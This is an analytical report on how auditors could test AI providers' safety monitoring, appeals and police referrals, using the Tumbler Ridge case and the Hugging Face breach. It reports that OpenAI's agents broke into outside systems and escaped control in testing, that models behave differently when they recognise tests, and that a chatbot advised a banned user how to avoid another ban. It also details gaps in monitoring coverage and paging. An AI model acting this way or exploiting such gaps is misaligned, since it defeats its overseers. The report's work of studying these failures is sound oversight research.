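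Suppose a provider says that within 24 hours of a ban, a program compares the banned user's email address, phone number and payment card with those of every other account, and that for the next year it blocks any new account that matches. To test the design of this control, the auditor would ask what a banned user would do next. If the free version of the product requires only an email address, the user can create a new one in two minutes and the program will find no match, so the design is ineffective even if the program has run perfectly every day.

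Suppose the provider adds device and network signals, so that a new email address is no longer enough to evade a ban. The auditor accepts the design, then checks how it operated by choosing 60 bans spread over the year. For 57 of them, the comparison ran on time and someone dealt with the matches. For the other three, all from March, it never ran because the program had been broken for nine days and nobody noticed. An auditor who had only watched the program run in December would have missed this failure.

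The two failures need different fixes. The provider can fix the March failure with an alarm that goes off when the program stops, but that alarm would not detect a program that compares the wrong details. An audit report that covered only the written procedure would give no warning of the March failure.

### Wrongly flagged users

The auditor also has to check how the provider treats users it has penalized by mistake. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company "may" notify users of an enforcement action and its reasons, "may" reassess the case if they appeal, and reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. For users covered by Britain's Online Safety Act, OpenAI aims to finish reviewing reports, appeals and complaints within 10 business days, though complex reports may take longer. An auditor could test whether OpenAI meets that target by comparing the date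 it received each case with the date it finished the review.

The appeals log is less helpful for measuring how often the provider makes mistakes. If a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 50 users appeal and 20 win, the provider has found 20 errors, but nobody has reviewed the other 950 bans. Some of those users had broken the rules, and others never received a notice or moved to a competitor. The auditor would need people who had no part in the original decisions to review a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed. A typical failure would be to send each appeal back to the reviewer who imposed the ban.

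People whom the company reports to the police may never find out, and so may be unable to appeal. In these cases, the auditor could ask whether the company records what the police found and uses it to correct its criteria.

### Reports to management and the board

OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee have oversight. To test reporting, an auditor would compare the papers these bodies received with the safety analytics behind them, then read the minutes to see whether anyone asked questions or ordered changes. The typical failure is a paper that lists what the monitoring caught but omits the backlog, the traffic exempt from monitoring, and any breakdowns in the monitoring itself.

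OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline. The figure could reflect more violent users, looser criteria or more reviewers. Its meaning also depends on whether investigators looked closely at 250 cases or 20,000. Directors who saw only the number of referrals would be no better informed than the public.

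An auditor would also have to establish why each category without data has none. In its EU report on content moderation for 2024, OpenAI stated that it had no data for certain required categories, and gave the example of having received no requests from member states. That is a good reason, but "no data" can also mean that nobody counted. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The updates will be comparable only if the company counts the same things the same way each time.

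### Which controls worked in the Tumbler Ridge case?

Detection, human review and the ban all broadly worked for the attacker's first ChatGPT account, which OpenAI closed in June 2025. An auditor would still want to know how long the violent conversations had gone on before OpenAI flagged them, and how long the reviewers took.

The decision not to tell the police is much harder to assess, because the parties disagree about how OpenAI made it. O'Leary said the case did not meet the threshold at the time. Mother Jones (2026) reported in April that staff had debated whether to notify the police and that company leaders had decided the case did not meet the threshold. The victims and their families allege that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Bond (2026) reported for NPR,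 in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that some of them also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs was involved in the decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part.

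The case file ought to settle most of this. An auditor would look in it for the criteria in force that month, the reviewers' recommendation, the name of the person who decided and the reason. There are three main possibilities:

- If everyone agreed that the case fell short of the criteria, the reviewers did their job and the criteria were badly designed.
- If the case met the criteria and a manager refused to refer it anyway, the control failed in operation.
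- If the criteria were vague enough to support either view, the weakness was again one of design, and the auditor would ask why the final say belonged to someone other than the investigators.

Marc Miller, Canada's culture minister, called the outcome "fundamentally a human error", according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. O'Leary's letter suggests the fault lay more in the design of the criteria. She wrote that OpenAI had made them more flexible because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence with ChatGPT. If the old criteria did depend on such details, a reviewer could have followed them exactly and still not called the police. But an auditor would not accept a letter from a company facing legal claims in place of the file.

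The control against repeat offenders failed, since OpenAI learned of the second account only after the attack. The province of British Columbia alleges that OpenAI held the user's name, email and IP addresses (which identify an internet connection) for both accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. An auditor would first check which of these details the matching system compared. The design was at fault if the system didn't compare a detail that the two accounts shared, and the operation was at fault if the system found a match and nobody acted on it.

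According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), the user kept the second account for about eight months, continued to discuss violence, told the chatbot about the earlier ban and received advice on how to avoid another. The magazine cites three unnamed sources and chat material that its reporter reviewed, and OpenAI did not respond to its questions. If this is right, the account contained plenty for the classifiers to detect. ChatGPT also refused some requests at first, so an auditor would ask whether a series of refusals, or a user's own mention of a ban, ever prompted a review. The auditor should be able to tell from the logs whether the classifiers examined these conversations and, if so, what scores they gave.

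### The changes OpenAI promised

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She promised to give Canadian police a direct point of contact, to detect repeat offenders better and prioritise the most dangerous, and to refer users in distress to local support. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan", according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. He wanted to know how reviewers make decisions, how the company applies its thresholds and how it balances privacy with public safety, which is close to what an auditor would ask.

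In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised Solomon that the company would apply its new standards to cases it had already flagged and report to the RCMP any that it should have referred, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). This review could produce unusually good evidence. If OpenAI re-examined 1,000 old cases and referred 30, an outsider could roughly estimate how many cases the old criteria had missed. An auditor would check that the 1,000 were all the relevant cases rather than a convenient selection. The review cannot find people whom the automated system never flagged, so finding them requires other methods.

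According to CNA, OpenAI announced further controls in October 2026: ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and the company may temporarily pause the user's account after several such conversations. An auditor would want to see what users do next, because a user whose account is paused has the same reason to open a second one as a user who is banned.

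### What the lawsuits may bring out

The courts may examine the case file before any auditor does. Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and 30 more people who were present at the shooting filed complaints on 2 September, according to Bond. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued on 21 September, alleging negligence and an unsafe product. All these suits are in California. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' claims, arguing that British Columbia's courts are more suitable, according to ABC Color's *Canadá cuestiona a OpenAI sobre chats de autora de la matanza* (2026).

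The province, which is paying for a new school, also wants the chat logs. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused provincial officials' request to see them, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The police, however, could obtain the records through legal process. An RCMP spokesman said that every company that had received a request from its investigators had complied, according to Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*.

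If the suits go ahead, lawyers could obtain internal messages and question the people who made the decision, which few auditors could do. But a court looks at a case that everyone already knows ended in a massacre. To find out whether the June 2025 decision was unusual, someone would have to compare it with other cases the same team closed that year, without knowing how those turned out.

### Lower thresholds report more innocent people

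After Tumbler Ridge, most of the pressure on OpenAI was to report more users. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, warned that this would mean wrongly flagging more people. He pointed to parents who were automatically reported for child abuse images after photographing their child in the bath, and to innocent people who struggled to get off no-fly lists. He argued that any such system has to draw a line somewhere between a person who is role-playing and one who might be serious.

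The tradeoff between recall and precision is especially severe here because attackers are rare among people who talk about violence. Suppose investigators review 10,000 accounts in a year, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone. Under strict criteria, the company reports 100 accounts to the police, including four of the ten. Under looser criteria, it reports 2,000, including eight. The police then receive four more real warnings, but also 1,896 more reports about people who would not have attacked anyone, or 474 for each additional attacker. Real warnings also fall from 4% of reports to 0.4%, so officers may give each report less attention.

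Four more chances to prevent a massacre may justify that harm. A quiet inquiry by a trained officer harms an innocent person far less than an armed visit, so the trade-off depends heavily on how the police respond to a report. The wider effect on users is harder to estimate. Al-Sibai described an angry reaction when people learned that OpenAI scanned conversations and might report them. People with violent thoughts may stop discussing them with anyone if they fear being reported.

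Providers can also catch more attackers without lowering their thresholds, by getting better at linking accounts that belong to the same person. If OpenAI had linked the second account to the first, its reviewers would have seen a banned user returning to the same subject, which is much stronger evidence than either account alone. Better matching would cause its own mistakes, for instance when family members share a computer, but the company would not have to report everyone who writes a violent story.

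An auditor can check whether the provider counted the innocent people reported before it moved its reporting threshold, and whether anyone senior saw the number. The auditor has no special authority to say what number is acceptable. A company that tracks only the attackers it missed will tend to keep loosening its criteria for reporting, while one that tracks only user complaints will tend to tighten them.

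### What did the Canadian AI Safety Institute see?

Canada came close to commissioning an outside review of these controls. After meeting Altman on 4 March 2026, Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body, to examine OpenAI's model and give his office technical advice, paNOW reported. By 10 April, the subject had changed from the model to OpenAI's "protocols". Solomon announced that day that the institute had gained access to all of them and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

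On 30 April Solomon retreated from that. He said the process was not finished and the institute was "working now on the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", Narcity reported. He indicated that the talks included sensitive information about algorithms, and described them as "probably a little beyond negotiating". The later statement is probably the better guide because it is more specific and more cautious. If so, the institute had some access by the end of April but not the full access he had announced three weeks earlier. He also said that the government did not understand "what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold", which complete protocols should have explained.

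The institute does not appear to have published a report since, and there is no public sign that it saw case files, reviewers' notes or the change log for the detection rules. It could have judged the design of OpenAI's controls from the written protocols alone, but not whether staff had followed them in June 2025. When Mother Jones published details of the conversations in late September, Solomon's office said he had not known what they contained, according to ABC Color.

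## How can an auditor measure what the monitoring misses?

A provider's case files contain only the conversations that its monitoring flagged. An auditor who re-read all of them could calculate precision by dividing the number of harmful conversations by the total, but would learn almost nothing about recall. Calculating recall also requires the number of harmful conversations that the monitoring missed, and those are scattered among millions of ordinary ones.

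Suppose a provider handles 10,000,000 conversations a day and its classifiers examine them all. They flag 10,000, of which 500 prove harmful, so precision is 5%. Recall is 50% if the classifiers missed another 500 harmful conversations, but only 5% if they missed 9,500. The case files and any dashboard that counts flagged cases would be identical either way.

### Three thousand clean readings

An auditor can read a random sample of the conversations that nobody flagged. But even if the auditor reads 3,000 of the 9,990,000 and finds no harm, the rest could still include many harmful conversations.

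Let p be the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful. The chance that one random conversation is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the largest p that could still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time, which is the usual convention for a 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

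p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean readings, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Applied to 9,990,000 conversations, that allows up to 9,990 missed conversations a day. The provider caught 500, so recall could be as low as 500 / (500 + 9,990), or 4.8%, but it could also be 99%. Harm is so rare in this traffic that an auditor can't distinguish between the two with 3,000 readings.

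| Random readings, all clean | Most misses per day (95% bound) | Recall is at least | Reading time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 9,990 | 4.8% | 150 hours |
| 60,000 | about 500 | 50% | 3,000 hours |
| 240,000 | about 125 | 80% | 12,000 hours |
| 540,000 | about 55 | 90% | 27,000 hours |

To show that recall is at least 50%, the auditor would need about 60,000 clean readings, which would take ten people about two months. If the traffic is similar every day, 2,000 readings from each of 30 days give the same bound as 60,000 from one day, but the bound then applies to the month as a whole, so one bad week could go unnoticed.

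Even a sample of 60,000 may be too small, because that figure assumes the auditor finds no missed harmful conversations in it. Suppose true recall is 80%, so the classifiers miss 125 harmful conversations a day. A random sample of 60,000 would then include 0.75 of them on average, and the chance of finding none is only 47%. If the auditor finds one, the lower bound on recall drops from 50% to about 39%, even though true recall is 80%.

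The auditor also has to decide whether to sample conversations or accounts. Someone reading single conversations would pass every request from the customer who spread an election campaign over a week. To catch that kind of misuse, the auditor would have to pick accounts at random and read a week or more of each, which takes far longer than reading a single conversation.

OpenAI does some of this random sampling on its own agents, sending 5% of the traffic that its probes do not flag to the reviewer model, the next layer of its internal monitoring. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In the hypothetical provider's traffic, 5% would be 499,500 conversations a day. If all of them were truly harmless, the provider could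 be missing at most about 60 harmful conversations a day, and recall would be at least 89%.

That is a much better bound than any human team could realistically achieve, but it holds only if the reviewer model misses nothing, and the sample can't measure what that model misses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model. The 5% sample therefore provides no check on some of OpenAI's most sensitive traffic.

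### Reading more just below the threshold

An auditor can find more misses per hour of reading by sampling the conversations most likely to contain them. Suppose again that the classifier flags every conversation scoring above 0.7 out of 1. Of the unflagged conversations, 90,000 score between 0.4 and 0.7, and the other 9,900,000 score lower. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations would include only about 27 that score between 0.4 and 0.7. The auditor could instead draw all 3,000 from that range, much as banks test transactions just below their alert thresholds.

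Suppose 10 of those 3,000 prove harmful. Each conversation read represents 30 in the band (90,000 / 3,000), so the band contains about 300 misses a day, with a 95% interval of roughly 140 to 550. Even at the low end of that interval, recall is at most about 78%. If the provider had claimed 95%, the auditor would have strong evidence against the claim after 150 hours of reading. The same effort spent on a purely random sample would most likely have found no misses.

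Reading near the threshold is therefore a good way to show that monitoring is worse than advertised, but not that it is good, because it puts no limit on how many of the 9,900,000 low-scoring conversations are harmful. If the auditor also reads 3,000 of those and finds no harm, by the rule of three there could still be as many as 9,900 misses among the 9,900,000, and recall could be as low as 4.7%. Each of the 3,000 represents 3,300 conversations, so finding a single harmful one would raise the estimated misses from 300 to 3,600 and cut estimated recall from 63% to 12%.

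Harm that a classifier partly recognises scores just under the threshold, but a kind of misuse it was not trained on may score close to zero. The auditor can look for such cases by ranking the same conversations another way, for instance with a different developer's classifier, or by starting from users' complaints. OpenAI has published a method called LASER, which combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth examining in a safety evaluation. Such tools would probably find misses that a random sample would not, but only random sampling can put an upper limit on how much misuse remains among the lowest-ranked conversations.

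To estimate recall, the auditor must record each conversation's chance of being sampled. An investigator who reads whatever looks suspicious may find more harm, but can't turn that count into a rate.

### Test cases planted by the auditor

The auditor could also write the harmful conversations instead of searching for them. With the provider's consent, the auditor sends 50 invented cases through ordinary accounts without telling the reviewers which ones they are. A few senior staff do know, so that nobody reports a test case to the police. For each case, the auditor checks whether the logs captured it and whether the monitoring flagged it.

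Suppose the monitoring catches 45 of the 50 planted cases. Measured recall is then 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. If true recall on such cases were below 78%, the chance of catching 45 or more would be under 2.5%, as would the chance of catching 45 or fewer if true recall were above 97%. With 500 planted cases and the same success rate, the interval would narrow to about 90% plus or minus three percentage points.

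Fifty planted cases therefore give a much more precise estimate than 3,000 random readings, because all of them are harmful. But the estimate covers only the harms the auditor thought of, written the way the auditor wrote them. If the provider caught 90% of all harmful conversations, the 500 it catches each day would imply that it misses about 56. But suppose it also missed 9,000 harmful conversations a day of a kind that no auditor had imagined. The monitoring would still catch 45 of the 50 planted cases, and an auditor who read 3,000 random conversations would have about a 7% chance of finding nothing.

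A single average can also mislead when the cases differ in difficulty. If 25 of the planted cases were blatant and 25 were subtle, the 45 catches might be all 25 blatant cases and 20 subtle ones. Recall on subtle cases would then be 80%, with an interval from about 59% to 93%. Real misusers presumably write subtle requests more often than blatant ones, so 80% is closer to what the provider needs to know than the overall 90%. The auditor should report recall for each type of harm and level of difficulty, even though the intervals will be wide.

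The provider must not have tuned its monitoring on the cases used to test it. OpenAI tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It reported that monitors running on its model GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those running on two sibling models, Terra and Luna, but did not publish the detection rates. According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledged that part of Sol's advantage arose because staff had optimised the monitoring instructions for it. An auditor who wanted an unbiased figure would write new cases for each audit and keep them secret until the test was over.

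Internal agents pose another difficulty, because a planted case may depend on a model misbehaving in a staged setting. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, warns that a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test, and that a setting which fooled one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In one study it describes, models that often reasoned about the test itself (OpenAI calls this "metagaming") unexpectedly respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use. If the same is true of monitoring, planted incidents would be more reliable for comparing this year's monitors with last year's than for estimating how many real incidents the company misses.

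### Who decides what is harmful?

All these calculations assume that someone can tell a harmful conversation from a harmless one. Many cases are easy, but careful readers can disagree about a novelist's detailed murder plan or a student's request for password-cracking code, and their disagreement can change the measured recall more than any improvement to the classifier.

Suppose two graders assess the same day's monitoring using different definitions of harm. The strict grader counts a conversation as harmful only if the user clearly intends harm. That grader finds 500 harmful conversations among those flagged and would find 125 among the rest, so recall is 80%. The broad grader also counts dangerous detail in fiction and idle questions. That grader finds 800 harmful conversations among those flagged and would find 2,125 among the rest, so recall is 27%. A provider that could choose the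 definition afterwards would have an obvious reason to choose the strict one. The auditor therefore has to fix a written definition, with worked examples, before reading any conversations. Where the definition is disputed, it is probably fairest to report recall under both definitions.

OpenAI's own system is split in this way, with separate AI investigators for security and for alignment, according to NDTV Profit. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as an agent entering a system without authorisation. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate risk. A transcript could be a true detection for one and a false alarm for the other, so a published count of "detections" means little unless the provider defines the term.

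Simple grading mistakes also matter, because harm is so rare. Suppose a grader reads 60,000 unflagged conversations and wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful. The grader would report about 60 false misses, when the sample probably contains zero or one real miss. Scaling up from those 60, the auditor would estimate 9,990 misses a day and a recall of 4.8%, even if true recall were 80%. A second person should therefore re-read every supposed miss, and a third should settle any disagreements.

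Graders also overlook harm, which makes monitoring look better than it is. If a grader notices only two-thirds of harmful conversations, 60,000 conversations graded harmless support a monitoring recall of at least 40% rather than 50%. The auditor can measure how much a grader overlooks by secretly adding known harmful conversations to the sample and counting how many the grader finds.

AI graders could make the larger samples practical. A model could read 540,000 conversations, which would take people 27,000 hours, and fewer people would see private messages. But if the grader is closely related to the classifier it is checking, both may miss the same harmful conversations. Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, are versions of Claude, so if a Claude model found no harm in the conversations they had passed, that would be weak evidence of good recall.

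Having people check a sample of the AI grader's work doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the model reads 540,000 random conversations and labels them all clean, and people then re-read 3,000 of them and agree. Without trusting the model, the auditor can again claim only a recall of at least 4.8%, based on the 3,000 human readings. To claim more, the auditor must measure the model's recall on known harmful cases, which include only harms that somebody thought of. For now, it seems reasonable to use AI graders to find misses, which people can confirm, and to be much more cautious when the graders find none.

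### Detection is one stage of four

A harmful conversation that the monitoring flags can still come to nothing. Suppose a provider's classifiers examine 85% of harmful conversations and flag 80% of those. Reviewers look at 90% of the harmful conversations that the classifiers flagged, and they make the right decision on 90% of the ones they look at. Out of 1,000 harmful conversations, the classifiers examine 850 and flag 680, reviewers look at 612, and about 551 end in the right action:

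0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.55

So the provider handles about 55% of harmful conversations properly, although none of the four figures looks alarming alone. The auditor has to measure each rate on the cases that reached that stage. For instance, if reviewers tend to skip long and difficult conversations, which may be harmful more often than the rest, the share of all flagged conversations that they read is the wrong rate to use.

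The multiplication also helps show which repair would improve the result most. Raising coverage to 100% would bring the share of harmful conversations handled properly to 65%, while raising recall from 80% to 90% would bring it only to 62%. However, the result is no more certain than its least certain measurement. If the 80% came from planted cases and the auditor replaced it with the 4.8% that 3,000 random readings can guarantee, the guaranteed share of harmful conversations handled properly would be about 3%.

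For some products, the last two stages happen outside the provider. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI runs a version of its agent monitoring on outside customers' use of its most capable models, but does not routinely pass the flagged cases to its own reviewers. The system can pause a conversation where the product supports that, and enterprise customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI may have no record of what those teams did with the alerts, so an auditor would have to ask the customers.

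The Hugging Face attack shows that monitoring can fail even after detection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later said the alert was one of several warning signs it missed or failed to act on. A test that measured only whether an alert appeared would have counted this case as a success.

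### Replaying the Hugging Face attack

Planted cases cover only harms that an auditor imagined, so a tester can also replay a real incident. The tester feeds the stored record of the incident into the current monitoring in its original order and notes when the first alert appears. At each step, the monitoring must receive only the information that existed at that moment. The time to detection is the delay between the first misbehaviour and the first alert, and the tester compares it with the time the harm took to occur.

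OpenAI published the results of such a replay in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which describes its expanded internal monitoring. Outside investigators looked into the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but the replay results are all self-reported, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the replay.

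In the real incident, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). In the replay, the alert came more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to stop the agents well before they reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

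That would be a large improvement, but the replay doesn't test what went wrong in July. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for misbehaviour were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations where the incident began, Diario TI reported. A replay starts with the monitors switched on, so it can measure only whether they detect the behaviour when they examine it. To confirm that the monitors now run on every evaluation, an auditor would need to check configuration records and compare the list of evaluations with the monitoring logs.

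A replay of one incident also can't measure false alarms. A monitor that raised an alert every half hour, whatever the agents were doing, would also have done well in the replay. The auditor would need to run the same settings on several weeks of ordinary traffic and count the alerts. OpenAI has said that false alarms prevent it from keeping its pagers on around the clock for all its internal traffic.

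The timing of an alert could well have mattered in July. According to Diario TI, OpenAI sends pages only during working hours, except for frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic. The incident began in an evaluation, which those exceptions don't appear to cover. If the break-in started on Saturday 11 July, an alert more than 30 hours earlier would probably have come on the Thursday or Friday. If it came on Friday morning, somebody would have had the rest of the day to respond. If it came at eight on Thursday evening, it might have waited until nine the next morning under the current paging hours, using up 13 of the 30 or so hours.

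According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said in August that staff would receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem and that work would pause automatically if nobody resolved it. By the end of October, some critical alerts could pause the affected work, but OpenAI was still building the safeguard that stops an agent when nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. An auditor could test that safeguard by raising a harmless alert on a Saturday night and leaving it unanswered.

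Time to detection is the sum of several delays. OpenAI says it is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart for frontier training and internal Codex traffic. High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes where paging is on, and in the September case a person started work three minutes after the alert. By these figures, a person would start work within about 48 minutes of the misbehaviour if no stage failed. An auditor should measure each delay separately, because a faster classifier doesn't make up for paging being switched off.

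OpenAI had run a replay before the one in October. Its August *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claimed that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Since a company can keep adjusting its monitoring until a replay succeeds, the best protection is to replay incidents that the engineers never used to adjust it. OpenAI has reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so it should have a fair number of these. If an auditor replayed 80 such incidents and the monitoring caught every one in time, the rule of three would put the miss rate for similar incidents below about 4%. That would be far stronger evidence than one successful replay, but it would leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

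Replays would work for customers' use as well. An auditor with access to the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case could run its conversations through the classifiers OpenAI used at the time and through the current ones, to see on which day, if any, each would have flagged the account. The auditor could do the same with cases the provider learned of from outside, through users' complaints or police requests. If 40 such cases prove harmful and the monitoring had already flagged 24 of them, estimated recall is 60%, with an interval of about 43% to 75%. People tend to report harm that has a visible victim, so this figure wouldn't cover someone quietly writing malware, for example.

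When reporting detection delays, the auditor has to include the cases the monitoring never caught. If the monitoring flagged eight of ten known accounts within a day and never flagged the other two, "80% were flagged within a day" is a better summary than "every detection came within a day", which is true but badly misleading.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days after the live September alert, The Tribune reported. But the public knows about this escape because the monitoring caught it, so the case can't be used to estimate recall. There might have been no other escapes that month, or five that nobody saw. An auditor could look for missed escapes by taking the network logs from a random set of training runs and checking every outside connection against the list of alerts.

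## How do financial auditors examine confidential company records?

An auditor who samples conversations or replays incidents has to read records that the provider keeps secret. Financial auditors have long done the same at public companies. Competitors would like to see a company's books, which show what it pays its suppliers, which customers pay late and how much each product earns. Investors only need to know whether the published totals are right, so an outside accountant reads the books and publishes an opinion a few pages long.

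### Secret books and a public opinion

British auditors have a legal right to see a company's books, accounts and vouchers at any time, and to require officers and employees to supply whatever information the auditors think necessary, according to the ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. The right doesn't cover legally privileged information. American auditors rely more on the threat of refusing to give an opinion on the accounts if a company withholds records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, generally won't accept accounts without an auditor's opinion.

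In return, auditors must keep what they learn secret. In the United States, this duty comes largely from the accounting profession, whose main body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), has a rule on confidential client information. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies, but the board did not adopt that rule or write its own. According to the background notes to the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, it left existing confidentiality duties in place. Someone auditing an AI provider who is not an accountant would have no such professional duty, so the provider would have to rely on a contract or a new law to protect its records.

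Auditors record their work in working papers, which the public doesn't see. Under the version of the PCAOB's *AS 1215* that takes effect on 15 December 2026, an experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to understand from these papers what the team did, what it found and who reviewed the work. The team must keep evidence that contradicts its conclusions. It has 14 days after releasing its report to assemble the final file, which it keeps for seven years. It may add to the file during that time but may not delete anything.

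Working papers on monitoring would create a privacy problem if they included the private messages in, say, 3,000 sampled conversations. The PCAOB lets auditors identify some of the items they tested without copying them, for instance by recording that they took every 40th invoice starting with number 452. Someone auditing an AI provider could similarly record each conversation's identifier and the grader's verdict. But if the provider deletes conversations after 30 days, nobody could check those verdicts later. The provider would have to keep the sampled conversations in restricted storage for as long as the auditor keeps the working papers.

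Finally, a public body, the PCAOB, inspects the auditors. It reviews portions of each firm's audits and parts of its quality control system. The law, as published on govinfo, requires inspections every year for firms that regularly audit more than 100 companies and at least every three years for the rest. Public companies and investment funds pay for the PCAOB through fees, which keeps it financially independent of the profession it inspects, as the SEC Historical Society explains. Investors still can't see a company's books, but they know that the PCAOB may check the auditor's work. AI auditing has no such inspector, though Brundage and colleagues propose one.

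### What Enron changed

Much of the American system of financial auditing dates from the collapse of Enron, a Houston energy company that used partnerships kept off its balance sheet to hide debts and inflate profits. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts year after year. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a partner who challenged the accounts risked losing both fees.

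When regulators began asking questions, Andersen staff shredded large quantities of Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then little of it was left.

The U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* to make corporate disclosures more accurate and reliable. The Act bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It requires a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, since managers have an interest in choosing someone lenient. The Act also addresses the destruction and fabrication of evidence.

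An auditor of AI monitoring could have similar conflicts of interest. A firm that had helped a provider write its classifier instructions would be assessing its own work. A research group that depends on the provider for early access to models might lose that access after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships, that people wait before moving between industry and audit roles, and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

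The Act also made managers responsible for the internal controls that keep the accounts accurate. A PCAOB background paper explains that management must assess these controls at the end of each fiscal year. Enron had formal controls, but its board waived the conflict-of-interest rules so that the finance chief could run some of the partnerships himself. An AI provider has the same weakness if an executive can overrule a police referral or loosen a detection rule.

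### Ranking the evidence

Financial auditors have explicit rules about which evidence to trust. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain themselves is more reliable than evidence they receive indirectly. Originals are better than copies. For tests of controls, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* also ranks four methods from weakest to strongest:

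| Method | Financial audit: does the company approve every invoice? | Monitoring audit: do the classifiers examine all API traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask a clerk how she approves invoices | Ask engineers whether any traffic bypasses the classifiers |
| Observation | Watch her approve some | Watch traffic reach the classifiers for an hour |
| Inspection | Read the signed approvals | Read the configuration files and logs for chosen days |
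| Reperformance | Repeat her checks on the same invoices | Rerun the classifiers on stored conversations and compare the scores with the log |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Observation only covers the time while the auditor is watching, when people may follow the procedure more carefully. The PCAOB also warns that auditors can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. For example, ten engineers who all believe that the classifiers cover everything may have read the same out-of-date document.

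By this ranking, most of what the public knows about AI monitoring is weak evidence. For example, an auditor could get better evidence than OpenAI's own timings for the September alert by reading the timestamps in OpenAI's paging system. If an outside company runs that system, asking that company for the timestamps would be better still.

### Following one case in both directions

Financial auditors often learn how a process works by following a single transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important step, they question the people who do the work. The PCAOB calls this a walkthrough and says it is often the most effective way to understand where errors could arise and which controls should stop them.

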